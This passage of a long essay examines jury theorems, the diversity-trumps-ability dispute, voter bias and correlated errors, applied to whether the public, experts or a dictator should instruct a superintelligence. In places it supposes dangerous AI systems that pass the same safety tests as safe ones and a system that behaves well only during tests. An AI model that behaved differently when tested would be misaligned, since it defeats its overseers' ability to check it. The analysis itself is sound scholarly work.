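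How many people this requires depends on how rare the missing insight is. If one person in a hundred has it, a random assembly of 500 will include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. If one person in 10,000 has it, the assembly will include one only about 5 per cent of the time, while a population of a million will have about a hundred. Going from an assembly to a whole population could therefore make a big difference here, unlike in the jury theorem with competent voters. But anyone with the insight would then have to get the attention of a million others.

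Landemore assumes that citizens meet some minimum standard of competence, and argues that adding an uninformed person will at worst delay the group, because deliberation filters out bad suggestions. This is much the same as the theorem's condition that no solver ever makes things worse. Romaniega objects that if we don't know what problems will arise, we also don't know who will be competent to handle them. If including some people would make the group's decisions worse, the same reasoning might favour including everyone above a threshold of ability, which is a form of rule by the knowledgeable.

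### The dispute over the theorem

Page once said that the claim that diversity trumps ability was as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated. The theorem required only that, for every option except the best, at least one solver could move away from it. Suppose options B and C are equally good and D is better. Some solvers move from B to C, others move from C to B, and nobody moves from either to D. This meets the requirement, but a group that starts at B or C never reaches D.

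Page replied in a 2015 letter that the condition requires a solver who can find an option of *higher* value, which rules the example out. Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. Kuehn argues that a rule for breaking ties is enough, since a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still gets to the checkout. Romaniega answers that such a rule would choose between B and C but never lead to D. Romaniega is right about this, but Page's stronger condition repairs the theorem, so the error matters less than Thompson's other objections.

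Most importantly, the repaired theorem does little more than restate its conditions. If each option short of the best has at least one solver who can improve on it, all the solvers together will reach the best. If the best solver sometimes fails alone, and copies add nothing, any number of copies will sometimes fail too. The random group does better because it is large enough to include every solver it needs, usually including a copy of the best one. The theorem therefore compares nearly the whole pool with one solver.

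Human experts are not copies of one another. Thompson points out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the house. Romaniega asks whether someone with an extremely hard mathematical problem should conjure up one Terence Tao or a hundred. Under the theorem's conditions, a hundred would do no better than one.

Page (2021) still presents the result as a contest between the best 20 solvers and a random 20. The simulation supports a claim like this within its own artificial setting, but the theorem does not. The simulation also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, no solver can leave the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest lies within the next 20 places, which happens about 1 per cent of the time.

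Thompson also doubts that diversity explains the simulation's result. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by how many positions differed in their lists of steps. On this measure, the random group scored 131 out of a possible 135 and the ten best solvers scored 120. But when Thompson built groups with the maximum diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have exploited for decades. Kuehn rejects most of Thompson's critique but considers this part valuable.

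Daniel Singer defends the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), and argues that the dispute shows we need to be clearer about what diversity is and how to measure it. Thompson's lists support this. The ten best solvers include one with steps of 10, 6 and 17 and another with steps of 17, 10 and 6. Hong and Page's measure rates them as completely different, yet both get stuck at the same points. A group can therefore get the maximum diversity score with only ten step lengths. The number of different steps available to the group explains its success much better.

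The simulation's notion of "ability" is a further difficulty. Berger, Singer and colleagues argue in *Diversität und Demokratie* that the best-performing solvers should not count as experts. This seems right, because the values are random, so success on one circle gives no particular reason to expect success on the next. A surgeon's skill, by contrast, does carry over from one patient to another.

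Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In this theorem members can disagree, and if one proposes a change and the next reverses it, the group stops where it was. The less diverse group, whose members never make things worse, always finds the best option. The more diverse group includes one member who makes things worse from a single starting point, and it sometimes misses the best option. Romaniega does not offer this as a fact about society, and rejects using either theorem as a guide to politics. But the result shows how much Landemore's argument depends on nobody obstructing the search.

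### What survives

These criticisms don't refute the idea that people who get stuck in different places can help one another. A candidate's individual score does not measure what that person would add to a team, and the tenth-best person may add nothing that the first nine lack. Kuehn complains that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, which is a fair defence of the model as an illustration of this mechanism. But an illustration doesn't show how often random groups beat experts in practice. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

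What diversity adds seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research in which diversity matters more when people estimate quantities, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical problems. Misiurewicz, however, gives an example with two-person teams in which ability matters more on the easier problems and diversity on the harder ones. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more diverse than groups of experts when there are many possible ways of searching and small changes to an option can greatly change its value (a "rugged" landscape). *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* shows that a team of any size can fail if its members are not creative enough.

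*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge 2025) calculates how much extra diversity would help a group of voters as much as a given gain in ability. In its model, voters sometimes copy an opinion leader, and a group is more diverse if its members copy less often. Suppose voters copy the leader 10 per cent of the time and, when they judge for themselves, are 40 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one. Raising that advantage to 50 points would help the group about as much as cutting the copying rate to 3.6 per cent. A group of experts who all follow one authority could therefore do worse than less able people who think for themselves. But experts can also think for themselves, and these results give no reason to prefer a diverse public to equally diverse experts.

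### Is choosing goals a search?

The condition that everyone values the options the same way suits technical problems. If engineers want the lightest bridge that will carry a given load, one of them can show the others a lighter design and they can check it. Much of the work of using a superintelligence would be like this, but its controllers could leave the search for means to the machine, which would be better at it than they are. They could not hand over the choice of ends without giving up control, and people may not agree on what counts as an improvement in ends.

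Romaniega makes a similar point about politics, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that people who judge proposals by different standards have no reason to converge on the same one. The utilitarian and the Christian from AI Impacts' argument would both count curing a disease as an improvement, and each could help the other find more such improvements. Once these run out, the utilitarian's next improvement will make things worse by the Christian's standard. If they keep taking turns, each will undo what the other has done, and if each has a veto, the search will stop. A group could settle such disagreements by majority vote and keep searching, but the Hong-Page theorem guarantees nothing about such a vote, and a bad early choice could lead the group away from options it would have preferred.

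Even people with the same values might not recognise an improvement. The theorem assumes that solvers see the value of an option as soon as they reach it, without effort or error. To compare two instructions to a superintelligence, people would have to predict what the world would be like under each, perhaps centuries from now. *The more the merrier?* suggests that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is good. Choosing a civilisation's long-term goals looks like an extreme case.

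The diversity theorems are a better fit for finding flaws in a proposed instruction. Suppose the controllers plan to tell a superintelligence to end traffic deaths, and a farmer points out that it could comply by closing every rural road. The controllers may never have thought of this, but they will see the problem at once. The more kinds of people they ask, the more such flaws they are likely to hear about. This is a good reason for any controller to consult widely, but a weaker reason to share control, because a dictator could also invite objections from everyone, though nobody could make the dictator act on them.

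## Are there right answers about superintelligence, and would voters tend to find them?

Jury theorems apply only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the group decides. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add that the facts that make an answer correct must not depend on who belongs to the group, how it deliberates or how it counts votes. Logical facts, such as whether an argument is valid, meet this condition, and so do empirical facts, such as the average global temperature in 2100. The correct answer in a parliament's vote on health spending also depends on facts about what is valuable, if such facts exist.

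The controller of a superintelligence would face questions of fact, questions of value, and mixtures of the two. Whether a new version of the system is safe to deploy is mostly a factual question. Once someone has decided which outcomes count as a disaster, the system will either cause one or not. What the future should contain, such as how many people and what kinds of lives, is a question of value. Most decisions would involve both. To decide whether a superintelligence should slow human ageing, voters would have to predict what longer lives would do to families, jobs and politics, and then judge whether that would be good.

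A factual question can have a correct answer that nobody can find. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that even an enormous group can be wrong when all the available evidence leaves a question open. Evidence about the safety of an unprecedented system will often be inconclusive in this way.

They also think the real trouble in politics is often that voters face an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, some people may vote for whoever best promotes the public good and others for whoever best satisfies the citizens' preferences. Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of mixed motivation. Suppose a plan for a superintelligence to dam a great river would benefit 40 per cent of voters, harm the other 60 per cent and do more harm than good overall. The 40 per cent vote for it out of self-interest. The rest vote for what they think is best for everyone, and two thirds of them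 correctly vote against it. The plan passes with 60 per cent of the vote, even though every voter had at least an even chance of answering their own question correctly.

### Can a value judgement be correct?

The political theorist Russell Muirhead criticizes Landemore's case for democracy, arguing that much of politics is not a search for right answers. People disagree about what counts as a problem, and no single definition is the right one. On controversial questions, politics can often do no better than balance competing claims, which leaves many citizens dissatisfied. If half of humanity wants a superintelligence to restore wilderness and the other half wants it to build cities, a compromise may be fair without being correct. Landemore deliberately leaves such basic conflicts of value out of her model.

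Muirhead values democracy for the legitimacy of its procedure. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to Muirhead, contends that procedure alone cannot make a government legitimate, so any legitimacy democracy has must come partly from its potential to decide well. Estlund similarly argues that tossing a coin to choose between two policies treats everybody equally, yet few people would want to be governed that way. This shows that people care about the quality of decisions, but some decisions can be better than others even if not every dispute has one correct answer.

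To those who doubt that there are moral truths, Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that jury theorems require much less than a moral law independent of human minds. A society might construct shared moral standards, which would then be social facts that voters could get right or wrong. But the standards must exist before the vote. If the vote creates them, the majority is right by definition and the theorems explain nothing.

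This reply works best where a society has already settled its principles. If a country firmly accepts that the state may not torture prisoners, its citizens can vote on whether a proposed instruction to a superintelligence would amount to torture, and a large group may well judge that better than one official. But the accuracy claim then means only that voters reliably apply their society's shared standards, which a large electorate would also do in a society that believes in a caste system. Existing standards may also offer no guidance on whether to replace biological humans with digital ones, or how to divide other galaxies.

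Someone who believes that moral facts hold regardless of what a society thinks can give "right answer" a stronger meaning, but then has less reason to trust voters. For centuries, most people with political rights in many societies accepted slavery. If slavery was wrong all along, their competence on that question was far below one half, and a larger electorate would have been more likely to get it wrong. People have changed their minds since then, which might show that moral competence improves, but nobody has an independent way to check.

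### The miracle of aggregation

Whether voters tend to be right is easier to study on factual questions. Surveys have long shown that most people know little about politics, but many scholars have concluded that this hardly matters. The economist Bryan Caplan explains their reasoning, known as the "miracle of aggregation", in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Suppose 1 per cent of voters know which of two options is better and the other 99 per cent choose at random. The random votes split almost evenly, so the informed voters decide the result.

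In an electorate of a million, the 10,000 informed voters give the better option an expected lead of 10,000 votes. Random votes by the rest typically shift that lead by about 1,000, so the better option is practically certain to win. This is Condorcet's theorem with an average competence of 0.505, a level at which the majority is reliable only in a very large electorate. In an assembly of 1,001 with ten informed members, the majority would be right only about 62 per cent of the time.

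The miracle also requires the uninformed voters to have no shared leaning. If they choose correctly 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, a difference too slight to notice in any individual, average competence falls to 0.495 and a million voters are practically certain to choose the worse option, despite the informed voters among them.

Caplan argues that real leanings are much larger. His main evidence, which he analyses in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, is a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same 37 questions. Critics suspect that economists think as they do because they are well paid, secure in their jobs or right-wing. Caplan therefore estimated how a typical member of the public would answer if they had an economist's training but the same income, job security, politics and level of education.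 A statistically significant gap remained on 31 of the 37 questions. The table gives average ratings of some possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, from 0 ("not a reason") to 2 ("a major reason").

| Possible reason | Typical member of the public | Same person with an economist's training |
|---|---|---|
| Companies send jobs overseas | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.58 | 0.46 |
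| Business profits are too high | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.19 | 0.49 |

When asked why petrol prices had recently gone up, 71 per cent of the public blamed oil companies' pursuit of profit, while 85 per cent of economists said supply and demand. Caplan groups such errors into four biases: against markets, against foreigners, in favour of preserving jobs for their own sake, and towards pessimism.

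In *Ideology and dystopia* (2008), the social theorist Jon Elster and Landemore accuse Caplan of biases in favour of markets and experts. The survey does measure disagreement with economists, which is not the same as error. Whether profits are "too high" is partly a question of value, and a whole profession can share a mistake. But later events settled some of the questions. The economists were much more confident than the public that American living standards would rise over the following five years, and living standards did rise. Even if the economists were wrong on several questions, the survey makes it hard to believe that the public's economic errors are random.

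Good intentions can make this problem worse. Income had almost no effect on people's answers, which Caplan takes as a sign that most people think about the economy as a whole rather than their own finances. When selfish voters misunderstand a policy, some still expect to gain from it and others to lose, so their votes partly cancel out. But voters who all want the best for society and share a mistaken theory will vote the same way. An electorate that wanted a superintelligence to help humanity could therefore make a worse mistake than one whose members wanted different things for themselves.

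### Would a better-informed group do better?

Caplan's remedy is to leave more decisions to markets. The philosopher Jason Brennan, another critic of the average voter, has suggested giving some people's votes more weight. Landemore's *Response to Brennan* describes the scheme: randomly selected citizens would design a questionnaire, and the answers would determine how much each vote counts. Brennan concedes that democracy is the best existing system. Landemore considers his weighted-voting proposal too elitist, inattentive to real experiments in deliberation and unlikely to work.

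Estlund objects to rule by the knowledgeable because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. That objection is compatible with evidence like Caplan's. His survey might show that economists know more about trade without giving other voters an adequate reason to accept being ruled by economists. Dietrich and Spiekermann add the practical worry that any sign of competence, such as a university degree, may mislead, so excluding people who lack it could make the group less accurate. Education does seem to be a useful sign of competence in economics. Caplan found that more education moved people's answers in the same direction as training in economics on 19 of the 37 questions, and in the opposite direction on only two.

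The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who debated Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate* (2006), thinks that the knowledge of highly educated people comes with dogmatism. They absorb so much information because they have theories to organise it, but those theories also lead them to filter out facts that do not fit. This would be especially harmful in decisions about superintelligence, because theories that experts have based on weaker systems may no longer hold.

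Elections are another way to find competent people. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020), where "epistocracy" means rule by the knowledgeable, accepts that representative government lets some citizens rule others. It defends this arrangement because well-designed institutions can select unusually competent policymakers and make them more competent in office. This is a good defence of elected government, but relying on it means giving up the idea that the electorate itself should choose a superintelligence's instructions.

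Organisers can try to make ordinary voters more competent instead of looking for better ones. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. Participants usually answer more of the factual questions correctly the second time, and members of citizens' assemblies also learn a lot about their subject. A small improvement in competence could increase a group's accuracy more than a huge increase in its size. If deliberation raised competence from 0.501 to 0.55, and errors stayed independent, an assembly of 1,001 would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a million voters who had not deliberated.

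Democracy Journal's *The New Libertarian Elitists* explains that argument can also help a group of biased people reach good decisions, because people favour their own side but are good at spotting nonsense from the other. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, only about one person in ten finds the answer alone, but nearly everyone accepts it once somebody explains it.

People can check the solution to the puzzle, and the organisers of a deliberative poll know the answers to its factual questions. Getting more of those questions right shows that participants learned what was in the briefing, but not that they became better at judging matters on which the briefing might be wrong. In *Democracy and Epistocracy*, Gunn (2014) similarly complains that Landemore's theory pays too little attention to where citizens' beliefs come from. An assembly on superintelligence would get most of its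 beliefs about the technology from whoever wrote its briefing papers.

### Questions without precedent

People learn to judge well when they make similar decisions many times and find out how each one went. Galton's butchers and farmers could estimate an ox's weight because they had seen many oxen weighed. The first electorate to instruct a superintelligence would have no such practice, and might not learn for decades whether it had chosen well. Experts would lack it too, and they disagree sharply even about how dangerous the technology is.

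Voters who are usually right about ordinary questions could still tend to be wrong about superintelligence. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that competence depends on the type of question. People may be right about most criminal cases but usually wrong about those in which a lying witness seems honest.

The same could happen in votes on whether to deploy new AI systems. Suppose nine in ten systems are safe, but the dangerous ones pass the same tests, so 80 per cent of voters approve a system of either kind. A voter is then right about 80 per cent of the safe systems and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, which is an average competence of 0.74. A large electorate would approve every system, including all the dangerous ones, and so do no better than a rule of approving everything, even though the classic theorem seems to imply that an electorate with this average would decide very well. For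 a decision that could be irreversible, voters' competence on dangerous systems is what matters, and it can be low even when their average competence is high.

The wording of a question could also change whether voters' competence is above or below one half, so whoever drafts it may have more influence than thousands of voters. If nobody has tested a system properly, a careful voter will answer no to both "Is there strong evidence that this system is dangerous?" and "Is there strong evidence that this system is safe?" The system goes ahead if the first question is on the ballot and stays off if the second is. Even if a change of wording only lowers competence from 0.52 to 0.48, the chance that an assembly of 1,001 is right falls from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

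Voters already have opinions about superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered American voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. In it, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. The figures are good evidence of what voters think, and anyone who believes that the public should decide has reason to take them seriously. But they are not evidence that voters are right, because a count of opinions cannot show whether the majority is competent, and nobody can check the prediction about control until someone builds a superintelligence. The question about building one is also partly about values, and it specifies that companies would do it, so people might have answered differently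 about an international laboratory.

### Would advice from the AI help?

A superintelligence could advise voters on what instructions to give it. Many of the errors in Caplan's survey are about how to get something people already want, such as a higher standard of living, and a good adviser could correct many of them. An AI that does what its controllers decide would also be honest if they told it to be, although honest advice can still be mistaken or answer the wrong question.

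Voters would then have to judge the advice. Suppose the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time and voters follow it 90 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their average competence is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

which is far better than most electorates could hope for. But whenever the adviser is wrong, nine voters in ten are wrong too, and a large majority repeats the mistake. The majority catches the adviser's errors only if voters are more likely than not to reject bad advice. That may be harder than answering the original question unaided, because the adviser would be much better than they are at nearly every mental task, including persuasion. (Advice that everybody hears also makes people's errors correlated.)

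Voters could check some advice more easily, by tracking how often the adviser's predictions come true or by asking it for a proof that simpler software can verify. These checks would help a lot with questions such as whether a dam will hold. They would help little with predictions about the next thousand years, and not at all with a dispute about what the future should contain.

Good advice also weakens the argument for having many voters, because a dictator could consult the same adviser. If advice makes one person right 99 per cent of the time on factual questions, even a perfect electorate would be only one percentage point better. Adding voters would then matter mainly on questions of value, where it is least clear that a correct answer exists.

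A more radical plan is to let AI vote on people's behalf. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, examined projects in which language models summarise citizens' views, write compromise statements or predict how someone would vote. In one project, 84 per cent of participants said that a statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy very well. This shows that a model can report a person's opinion, but not that it can improve it. Lazar and Manuali's evidence that models summarise long documents badly dates from 2024 and is probably obsolete. They also doubt that AI representatives would be as diverse as the people they stand for, and note that people represented by an AI built from an initial survey have no chance to change their minds after meeting opponents. This last objection would apply even if the AI perfectly copied a voter's current opinions.

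### Should the public or experts choose an AI's values?

Researchers who work on aligning AI with human values already argue about who should choose those values. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), a mathematical paper on correlated voters, cites several works that bring Condorcet's theorem into debates on AI ethics. One is by Steingrüber and Baum, whose doubts about using the theorem to defend public choice were discussed earlier. Most of their paper concerns a different defence, which does not require the public to be more accurate than experts.

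Steingrüber and Baum first separate choosing an AI's values from building an AI that follows them. MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that, where reasonable people disagree about morality, the leading alignment methods provide neither enough evidence nor enough political legitimacy. These methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and giving it a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a machine. Either the public or a panel of philosophers could supply the ratings or write the principles.

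A proof of which values are correct would justify imposing them, but nobody can give one, so supporters of public choice hope to justify the result politically by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this idea is about coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. They haven't coerced you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but if everyone has to shop through that assistant, they have limited your freedom and owe you a justification.

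To turn this into a case for public choice, its supporters have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that such coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could neither avoid it nor justify it another way. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with every step. A democratic procedure assumes values, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected may reject. The values everyone accepts may also be too few to guide an AI, and adding more brings back the coercion.

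Experts could reply by making sure that people always have a choice between AIs with different values, or by using a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose experts give a 60 per cent probability to a theory on which buying the meat is worth +1, and 40 per cent to one on which it is worth −10. The weighted total is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so under this rule the assistant should refuse. This gives the experts a reason for the refusal even though they think that eating meat is probably fine. But it may not satisfy the customer, who may reject the probabilities, the scores or the rule.

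Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the public and experts may each be inadequate alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against any one AI gaining a monopoly. For example, the public might list the considerations that matter, and experts might add some that it had missed. Steingrüber and Baum wrote about AI systems in general, but if a single superintelligence carried out one controller's decisions everywhere, nobody could switch to another AI. The experts' first reply would then fail, and the argument from coercion would be at its strongest. That argument would support giving people a say even if their votes made the decisions slightly less accurate.

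## What happens to a majority when voters share sources?

A secret ballot stops voters from copying or pressuring one another when they vote, but it usually doesn't make their votes independent. Suppose an electorate is deciding by secret ballot whether a superintelligence should run the world's power grids, and everyone has read the same safety assessment. If the assessment has missed a serious fault, most voters will make the same mistake.

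A *common cause* is anything that shapes several people's judgements at once, as the assessment does here. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that they cannot influence one another. The economists still rely on the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same faulty assumptions about financial markets. Even something unrelated to the economy, such as weather that gives them all a headache, can correlate their errors.

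Common causes usually make voters err together, so their errors don't cancel out. If one voter is wrong, that is a sign that the shared evidence is misleading, which makes the next voter more likely to be wrong too. In Dietrich's extreme case, 99 of the first 100 voters have chosen the wrong option, and anyone who knew this would expect the remaining voter to have chosen it as well.

### Holding the common causes fixed

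One way to repair Condorcet's theorem relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things tend to occur together but do not affect each other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed. Among voters who have all read the same flawed assessment, one person's error depends only on individual factors, such as how carefully that person read it, and does not help predict anyone else's error.

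The *conditional jury theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, holds a chosen set of facts fixed, which can include the correct answer, the shared evidence and anything else that affects several voters. It assumes that, however these facts turn out, the votes are independent and all voters have the same competence, above one half. Both of Condorcet's conclusions then follow.

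The most common version holds only the correct answer fixed, which matters when one answer is easier to recognise than the other. In the earlier example of dangerous AI systems that pass the same tests as safe ones, voters had an average competence of 0.74 but only 0.2 on the dangerous systems. The conditional theorem doesn't apply to these voters because it requires competence above one half on both safe and dangerous systems.

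Dietrich's 2008 paper shows why the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are almost never justified together. To make the votes independent, we have to hold fixed all the causes that voters share. But some combinations of causes mislead most voters, as when a lying witness seems honest to a jury, and then a voter's chance of being right is below one half. If we don't hold the testimony fixed, jurors are competent on average, but their errors are correlated because they all heard the same testimony.

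If we consider only the decision at hand, independence is a reasonable assumption, but nobody can tell whether the voters are competent. An observer might see that a safety assessment strongly favours deploying a system and predict that 90 per cent of people will vote to deploy it. Average competence is then about 0.9 if the system is safe and about 0.1 if it isn't, but whether it is safe is what people are voting to decide.

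Dietrich argues that most people are competent across a broad class of questions, partly because anyone who noticed they were wrong more often than right could reverse every judgement. That is plausible for judges or doctors who learn how their cases turned out, but less plausible for voters instructing a superintelligence, who would have no such feedback at first.

### A ceiling on the majority's accuracy

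Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma by letting competence vary from one problem to another. They assume that votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, and that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. They also assume that, for any amount *e*, a competence of ½ + *e* is at least as likely as a competence of ½ − *e*. For example, competence must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4.

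Under these assumptions of the *competence-sensitive jury theorem*, adding voters never makes the majority less reliable, but its reliability approaches a ceiling. The ceiling equals the probability that competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. It is below 100 per cent unless voters are competent on every problem.

Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on 80 per cent of questions, where each voter's competence is 0.6, and misleading on the other 20 per cent, where it is 0.4. One voter is right with probability

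0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

A very large electorate is almost certain to be right when the evidence is helpful and almost certain to be wrong when it is misleading, so it is right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the evidence is helpful. The table compares these voters with independent voters of the same average competence.

| Voters | Shared evidence | Independent voters at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
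| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 65% | 66% |
| 101 | 79% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 80% | over 99.9% |

In a small group, the shared evidence makes almost no difference. If one voter is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises only from 44 to 45.5 per cent. The correlation between two votes is about 0.026, which is the variance of competence across questions (0.0064) divided by the variance of a single vote (0.2464). A correlation this weak would be hard to detect in a committee, but it prevents a majority of even billions of voters from being right more than 80 per cent of the time, a ceiling that an assembly of 1,001 already reaches.

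Shared evidence also makes a large majority a weaker sign that the winning option is correct. If a million people voted independently and 60 per cent chose the same option, their lead of 200,000 votes would make that option almost certain to be correct. In the example with shared evidence, its chance of being correct is 80 per cent, assuming both options were equally likely beforehand. We would expect a 60 to 40 split whether the evidence was helpful or misleading, so counting another million votes would not change that chance.

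Making voters better at questions they already tend to get right would not raise the ceiling. A vast electorate would still be right 80 per cent of the time if voters' competence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 when the evidence is helpful, but the ceiling would disappear if their competence rose from 0.4 to just above 0.5 when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore think that deliberation and education matter much more than the classic theorem suggests. Deliberation gives voters more sources in common, but it can also expose a weakness in the evidence that most of them had missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation can be expected to usually improve judgement, though it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader more influence.

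The assumption that competence is more often high than low is essential. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who face easy and difficult questions equally often, with a competence of 0.99 on the easy questions and 0.49 on the difficult. One such voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 71 per cent of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 63 per cent and a majority of 10,001 about 51 per cent. Larger groups do worse because, as a group grows, it becomes almost certain to get the difficult questions wrong, while a single voter gets nearly half of them right. If questions about superintelligence are like this, a large electorate would be a worse controller than one randomly chosen citizen.

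A group could avoid the ceiling if every new member brought new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chemists who each run their own experiment to find out whether a liquid contains a certain molecule, so each added chemist adds data. But if the liquid's acidity spoiled the test, it would do so in every experiment. Separate teams could similarly test a superintelligence, but a system that behaved well only during tests might fool every team.

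Most voters do no experiments and depend on a few sources. In 2004 Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List showed that, as Pivato puts it, even a very large population cannot be more reliable than the small set of sources everyone relies on. Suppose every voter follows one of three independent news outlets, each right 60 per cent of the time. If each outlet has fewer than half the voters, the majority is right whenever at least two outlets are right, which happens 64.8 per cent of the time however many voters there are.

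### Copying an opinion leader

Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced a simple model of a common cause in 1989. An *opinion leader*, who does not vote, forms a judgement. Each voter copies that judgement with probability *c* and otherwise makes an independent one. In the original model, the leader and the voters all have the same competence *p*. Copying therefore does not change each voter's chance of being right, so its damage to the group is easy to overlook.

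If the leader is right, each voter is right with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. This is above one half whenever *p* is, so a vast electorate is practically certain to be right as well. If the leader is wrong, only voters who think for themselves can be right, and each voter's chance falls to (1 − *c*)*p*. The electorate corrects the leader's mistake only if this is still above one half, which requires

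*c* < (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*).

At *p* = 0.6 the limit is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. A very large electorate is almost always right if voters copy the leader less often than that. If they copy more often, it is right exactly when the leader is, which is 60 per cent of the time.

Karge derives the correlation between votes from the probability *c* that a voter copies the leader. Two voters' votes are linked only when both copy the leader, so if the leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between those votes is *c*².

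| Competence | Copying limit | Correlation at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 0.20 |

Independence therefore matters most for electorates of barely competent voters, which seemed to gain most from their size. If each voter has a competence of 0.51 and copies the leader one time in forty, a vast electorate is right only 51 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.0004 would be extremely hard to detect, so nobody could be confident that a real electorate of this kind was below the limit.

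Above the limit, adding voters can make the group less accurate. Suppose voters with a competence of 0.6 copy the leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, their competence falls to 0.48. A group of 101 is right about 74 per cent of the time, because it sometimes outvotes a mistaken leader by chance. A group of 1,001 is right about 64 per cent of the time, and a group of a million 60 per cent. If the voters copy the leader only one time in ten, the group of 1,001 is right 99.8 per cent of the time.

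Karge's version of the theorem, which allows several options and voters of unequal competence, guarantees a minimum accuracy. Suppose there are five options, and voters are on average 30 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one. Suppose also that they copy a leader a tenth of the time, and that the leader is right half the time. Then 100 voters are right at least 48 per cent of the time, and 1,000 voters are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Large groups can therefore be accurate despite some copying if their members are clearly competent.

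A good leader can also improve a bad electorate. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.49 when they judge for themselves, but each copies an expert one time in twenty, and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time. Their competence rises to 0.5155 whenever the expert is right, so a vast electorate is right 90 per cent of the time instead of almost never. David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable in some conditions. The electorate here still does no better than the expert, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer it to the expert as a controller. But if other arguments favour letting the voters decide, that accuracy could be a reason to worry less about their poor judgement.

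### The effective number of voters

When a group averages numerical guesses, a similar limit follows from a short calculation. Let each person's error have variance *s*², and let any two people's errors have correlation *r*. Their covariance is then *rs*². The variance of the sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so it is *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

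*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. In the suitcase example, *r* is one third because the shared scale accounted for a third of the variance in each person's error.

The average of *m* independent guesses would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the *effective number of voters*, the number of independent people who would be as informative as the correlated group:

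*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| People | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

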